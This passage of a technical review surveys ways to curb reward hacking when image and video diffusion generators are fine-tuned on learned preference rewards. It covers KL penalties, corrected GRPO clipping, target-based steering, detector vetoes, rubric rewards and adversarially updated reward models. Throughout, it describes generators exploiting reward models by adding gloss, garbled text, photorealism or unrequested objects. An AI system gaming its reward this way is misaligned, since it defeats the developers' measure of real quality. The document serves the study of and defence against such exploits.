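Kim and colleagues suspect that image quality fell because they had tuned the method on judgements of prompt match, but the formula suggests another reason. If a score is the sum of a part $a(x)$ that depends only on the image, such as its general polish, and a part that depends on how well the image fits the prompt, then the factor $e^{a(x)/\tau}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. TextNorm therefore removes any bonus an image would get under every prompt. That should help against exploits such as gloss or saturation, but it also removes the reward for looking good. Any protection in these experiments may come as much from this cancellation as from using two models.

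### What nobody has tested

Raising the reward where the estimate is uncertain, instead of lowering it, can also work. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) does this with a method called SEIKO, which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetic scores in several rounds and collected new scores in each. The two uncertainty-seeking versions reached 8.17 and 7.77, compared with 6.24 for a version that only followed its current best estimate. Seeking out uncertain images helps when they are scored afterwards, because the new scores correct wrong guesses, but a frozen reward model never gets that correction. The aesthetic predictor also served as the true score in these experiments, so they didn't test whether people would have liked the images.

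*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) tests fine-tuning with a conservative term on image generators, comparing it with standard reinforcement learning without one. Its reward model is trained on a fixed dataset in which every example has a value, rather than on people's choices between images. The results are therefore more relevant to conservative fine-tuning in general than to whether comparing several preference models would reveal their errors.

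Language-model experiments have trained models on the lowest score from several preference models for the same target, and have compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty with the same ensemble members. No published experiment appears to have done either for an image or video generator. Visual studies instead combine whatever public scorers are available. These differ in data, architecture and often purpose, which may make their errors less alike but also makes their disagreements harder to interpret.

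There is even less evidence for video. Yuan and colleagues worked only with still images, and *GARDO* names video as an open question because its gate requires running additional scorers. An ensemble could need considerable computing time if its members reason before scoring. At VR-Thinker's speed, five such models run one after another would take nearly 38 seconds to compare two videos.

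## What do limits on the generator and penalties for known exploits add?

Developers can also restrain a generator by limiting how far training moves it, penalising faults they have already seen, or updating the reward model as the generator changes. None of these methods requires comparing several reward models.

### What a KL penalty costs

A KL penalty discourages every move away from the reference model, so it works without anyone knowing what the exploits look like. How much improvement it sacrifices varies widely. Two papers report Flow-GRPO runs that trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, so the penalty kept about 91% of the gain. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise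 from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty and only to 21.84 with it, which keeps about 13%. The weight of the penalty probably explains most of the difference. Mao and colleagues say that a large weight blocks learning and a small one doesn't prevent hacking.

A larger KL weight doesn't reliably protect image quality either. In *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Z-Image on four rewards, once with a default KL weight and once with a larger one. Each cell shows the result for the default weight, then for the larger one. CLIP-IQA, like DeQA, is an automatic measure of image quality.

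| Training reward | Reward reached | Match to prompt (DPG) | DeQA | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 → 0.952 | 79.8 → 83.3 | 3.24 → 3.17 | 0.75 → 0.60 |
| PickScore | 0.842 → 0.830 | 82.8 → 82.2 | 3.71 → 3.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 → 0.350 | 80.4 → 82.8 | 4.05 → 3.38 | 0.80 → 0.53 |
| Several rewards | 1.456 → 1.407 | 85.8 → 85.7 | 3.87 → 3.51 | 0.74 → 0.65 |

The larger penalty improved the match to the prompt in two of the four settings but lowered both quality measures in all four. It probably pulled the generator back towards the poor images that the original model produces without classifier-free guidance. Generators normally rely on this guidance, in which the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it at each denoising step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. The penalty, however, compares the trained model with the original's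 unguided prediction. Without guidance, the original Z-Image scores only 3.02 on DeQA and 0.62 on CLIP-IQA, against 3.92 and 0.88 with strong guidance.

Zheng and colleagues give a related explanation, that a KL penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction. Their method adds a loss that nudges each prediction in the direction guidance would have moved it. This raised DeQA to between 4.33 and 4.46, while rewards stayed within 3% of those in the default runs or exceeded them. Some of the DeQA gain may be excessive sharpening, since one run scored 2,063 on a sharpness measure, compared with 1,279 for the strongly guided original. People would have to compare the images to find out. In the same experiments, *GARDO*'s selective penalty produced the lowest reward in every setting, so its earlier success may not carry over to other generators.

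There is less evidence outside still images. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) applies a KL penalty at several denoising steps and shows that the divergence stays low. This confirms that the penalty limits divergence, but it is little evidence about hacking. For generated human motion, *EasyTune* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced overfitting and increased variety but slightly reduced quality.

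### Stopping early

Early stopping does not change the training objective. A developer checks a gold measure at intervals and keeps the checkpoint that scores best on it. This works well if the generator improves before it starts to exploit the reward.

Sometimes the generator hardly improves. Ban and colleagues evaluated each run at five checkpoints, 30 rounds apart, and reported the best. They trained Ideogram 4, an open-weight generator, on a preference reward and a reward for correctly rendered text. Gemini preferred the best checkpoint to the original in only 26.6% of comparisons when the Arena preference model supplied the preference reward, and in 33.4% when PickScore did. Stopping before round 30 might have limited the damage, but it would also have left little time for improvement.

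Early stopping also ends all learning. If a run combines several rewards, the generator may still be getting better at following prompts when it begins to exploit the preference model.

### Making the clip work

GRPO's clipping is meant to limit each update. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a denoising step under the updated generator, divided by its probability under the generator that made the image. If the image has a positive advantage, the incentive to make the step more likely should disappear once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that this upper limit doesn't work in Flow-GRPO.

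The problem comes from the random noise in each step. Suppose an update shifts the predicted mean of a step by $\delta$ times the standard deviation of that noise. Then

$$\log\rho = -\frac{\delta^2}{2}-\delta z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The first term is always negative, so the typical ratio is below 1. With $\delta=1$, about 31% of ratios exceed 1, and with $\delta=4$ only about 2% do. Large updates therefore seldom reach the upper limit, although they easily pass the lower one, which applies to images with negative advantages. Training restrains the generator's retreat from low-scoring images but not its pursuit of high-scoring ones. In the measurements, no sample passed the upper limit at any denoising step.

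The correction removes the negative term and rescales the result by the standard deviation of the noise, $s$:

$$\log\hat\rho = s\left(\log\rho+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\right)$$

This centres the log ratio on zero and makes its spread similar across denoising steps, so one clipping range works for all of them. A second change balances gradient sizes across steps.

Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with GenEval, text accuracy or PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty. They also tracked a gold score that combined HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Under Flow-GRPO, the gold score fell as the training reward rose, but with the corrected clipping it stayed steady at a comparable training reward. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks and clearly favoured the corrected version on image quality.

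The composite is a more independent check on those two tasks than on PickScore, because PickScore may share biases with the other preference models. The human evaluation didn't cover the PickScore runs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the corrected version also used a lower learning rate than Flow-GRPO (0.0001 versus 0.0003), which could itself have reduced the drift.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports that a KL penalty of weight 0.04 slowed Flow-GRPO substantially on the text task. With the same penalty, the corrected version learned faster and reached a higher gold score. The supplement attributes this to cutting off harmful updates while leaving benign ones alone. But the ratio measures only how much a step's probability has changed, not whether the image improved. It is also calculated against a recent version of the generator, so clipping limits the speed of drift but not the total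 distance.

### Steering only as far as a target

It is also possible to raise the reward without training the generator. Ideal training under a KL penalty reweights the original generator's distribution, $p_0$, by an exponential of the reward, as *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, aim for a distribution of the same form during generation:

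$$p_b(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{b\,r(x)}$$

For each prompt, the TRAILMIX method chooses the smallest steering strength $b$ for which the mean reward reaches a target $\tau$.

Suppose the reward is 1 for an image that satisfies the prompt and 0 otherwise, and the target is 0.5. If the original generator succeeds 60% of the time, $b$ is 0 and nothing changes. If it succeeds 20% of the time, $b$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. At 2%, $b$ is 3.89.

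When a finite $b$ reaches the target, no other distribution with a mean reward of at least $\tau$ is closer to the original in KL divergence. To see why, take any distribution $Q$ that meets the target and write $Z$ for the constant that makes $p_b$ sum to one. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_b)+b\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\log Z\;\ge\; b\tau-\log Z = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_b\,\|\,p_0)$$

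where the last step holds because $p_b$ just reaches the target if $b$ is above zero.

TRAILMIX starts several denoising runs in parallel, usually four. At set points it quickly previews each run's finished image, scores the previews with ImageReward, and calculates the smallest weighting strength that would bring their weighted mean score to the target. It then copies promising runs and drops others, and finally returns the highest-scoring image. Choosing the top scorer goes beyond the smallest change needed to reach the target and, like any best-of-n selection, favours images that ImageReward overrates.

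On the generator SDXL, TRAILMIX raised the GenEval score from 54.0 to 69.4, about the same as choosing the best of eight images (69.2). On rare combinations of several objects, GPT-4o rated its images at 69.0, compared with 62.7 for the best of eight. TRAILMIX used 928 network evaluations per image, compared with 200 for an ordinary image and 1,600 for the best of eight. Steering requires extra computation for every image, whereas training is done once.

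These benchmarks measure how well images match their prompts, so they don't show whether steering avoids exploits such as gloss. The target gives the optimisation a stopping point, which ordinary preference training lacks, but the target is the same for every prompt. If no good picture of a grey wall can score as high as $\tau$, the method will keep increasing $b$ and favour whichever images ImageReward overrates. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a harmless change either, because the change that reaches the target with the least divergence may be an exploit.

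### Vetoes for faults that someone has seen

Ban and colleagues used a very light KL penalty and tried to identify bad behaviour directly. They combined their preference model with two checklists, which the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answered for each image. The first has about 18 questions per prompt on whether the requested content is there. The second covers unwanted additions and applies only to prompts that a classifier labelled as strict, about 31% of the training set. A request for a logo with no background is strict in this sense, while "A country road in an Impressionist style" leaves room for a few flowers.

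After a first round of training, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had asked for, and it turned requested illustrations into photographs. They wrote a detector for each:

- The text detector looks at a single image and asks whether it contains gibberish or unintended repetition.
- The style detector shows the new image beside one that the frozen original made from the same prompt, asks which is more photorealistic, and repeats the question with the order reversed. It applies only when photorealism would conflict with the prompt.

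A detection cancels any above-average preference score. If $z$ is an image's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault, the corrected score is

$$\bar z = z - v\max(z,0)$$

If an image has garbled text, a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. Clean images get no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detectors' checks. The veto is fairly mild, because the garbled image, at 0, still ranks above a clean one at −0.5 and keeps any reward for faithfulness.

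The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained FLUX.2 to the original, for each of the two preference models used in training. The margins of error are about 2.5 points.

| Training rewards | With Arena's preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints (no detectors) | 64.2% | 58.1% |
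| The same three rewards, with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the models with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Detectors as an added reward, not a veto | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Vetoes on every prompt, even where unsuitable | 55.9% | 57.0% |

Adding the detectors' verdicts as a fourth reward did far worse than using them as vetoes. Normalisation may be part of the reason. If 5% of images fail a check and the results are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a failing image scores about 4.4 units below the mean, far more than a typical difference in preference. A false alarm would then bring a large penalty, whereas a mistaken veto can only remove a preference bonus.

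The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, however. The model trained with them won slightly less often than the one without, but the difference could easily be chance. On 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, the two tied at 56.3%. The vetoes did raise the share of wins that clean text accounted for, from 3% to 9%. The two models also failed on different prompts, so averaging their weights helped. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run with vetoes helped less, at 64.4% with the Arena model. But the experiments don't include an average of two different models trained without vetoes, so the gain may come from combining any two sufficiently different runs.

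Human votes show the same pattern. In blind votes on Arena, the original FLUX.2 scored 1,133, the model without vetoes 1,190 and the averaged model 1,202. The model without vetoes gained about 57 points over the original, which corresponds to winning 58% of direct comparisons. The averaged model's further 12 points are within the margins of error of roughly 13 points. Voters never rated the veto-trained model separately. Most of the improvement in the votes therefore came before the detectors were added, from a reward that combined preference with explicit requirements.

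Training the preference model on more votes also helped. With the same three rewards and no detectors, the win rate was 53.7% when the preference model had learned from about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set of over 5 million. The four preference models were checkpoints from a single training run, so those that had seen more votes had also trained for longer.

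### Rules learned from a few hundred votes

*AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the preference model with a list of explicit rules. A language model compares 256 pairs of images on which people have voted and proposes reasons for their choices, phrased as reusable rules. A regression then keeps the 20 rules that best predict the votes and gives each a positive weight $w_j$. New rules come from pairs that the current list ranks wrongly. The reward for image $x$ under prompt $y$ is

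$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j\,P(\text{"yes"}\mid x,y,\text{rule }j)$$

In one example, the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Under the rules, the same image scored well for surface quality but poorly for structure and prompt details. A generator trained on the rules kept the requested objects and their arrangement. Both runs had a KL penalty of weight 0.01, so a uniform penalty of that size did not prevent the exploit.

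On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, training on HPSv3 lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while training on the rules raised it to 62.7. Thirty people also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the rule-trained generator's image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from an even split. The reported interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is probably too narrow because it seems to have been calculated as if all 600 choices were independent, although they involve only 20 prompts.

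The rules come from votes on ordinary images rather than an audit of a hacked generator, so they cover a new exploit only if it breaks a general rule. Their scores are also added together, so a very polished image can make up for a missing object. The refinement takes two to four hours on four GPUs, but scoring takes 20 model calls per image, or 800,000 calls for 10,000 prompts with four images each. Readable rules do let a developer see which criterion an image failed, as does Hong and colleagues' artifact question.

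### A reward that changes with the generator

Mao and colleagues keep training the reward model while it trains the generator. For each prompt, they made eight reference images with Qwen-Image, a newer generator than the Stable Diffusion 3 model they were training. When the average score of the generated images rises above that of the references, they treat it as a sign of hacking. They then train part of PickScore to score the references high and the generated images low, by minimising

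$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[\log R(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-R(x))]$$

If glossy images have been getting too much reward and the references are less glossy, this update reduces the reward for gloss without anyone having to identify the problem. But it labels every generated image as bad, including good ones, and it can also penalise harmless differences from Qwen-Image's style.

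The generator reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82. Twelve evaluators compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the adversarial version to Flow-GRPO's for image quality 70% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for aesthetics instead.) In a separate experiment on text rendering, the new method won 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics. That experiment didn't test an adversarial reward, because Mao and colleagues kept the text reward fixed and added a bonus for similarity to a reference image.

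Some of the old biases remained. Compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3, the PickScore version won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but did worse on image quality, and the text version followed prompts better but looked slightly worse. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a general image-recognition network, and trained a small classifier on its features to separate reference images from generated ones. This version beat the original on prompt match, image quality and aesthetics, winning 72.4% of comparisons on aesthetics. Its PickScore was 21.90, compared with 21.70 for the original, so a developer watching that score would have seen almost no progress.

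Part of the success may come from copying a stronger generator. But evaluators preferred the DINOv2 version to ordinary fine-tuning on reference images in over 70% of comparisons on aesthetics and quality, so copying doesn't explain all of it. What counts as good still depends on the references. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction images as references, the generator adopted those styles.

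### What a developer has to know in advance

Suppose adding a small dog to any scene raises a generator's score by 0.1, and nobody has seen this exploit before. A KL penalty of weight 0.1 limits the damage without having to target the exploit, but the optimal solution still multiplies the likelihood of an image with the dog, relative to one without it, by about 2.7. A correctly drawn hand that raises the score by 0.1 becomes more common by the same factor. Changing the weight affects both equally, so no weight can suppress the exploit without also suppressing the improvement.

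Ban and colleagues' two detectors would miss the dog because it is neither garbled text nor a change of style. Their constraint checklist could catch it, but only on strict prompts. An adversarial reward could learn to penalize the dog if dogs were rarer in the reference images than in the generated ones. However, this method needs good reference images, and it might also penalize a real improvement that they lack.

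Finding and blocking an exploit also takes time. Ban and colleagues had to train a model, examine its failures, write the detectors and train again. They did this once, so it is unknown whether a second audit would have found the generator using a new exploit in place of the two they had blocked.
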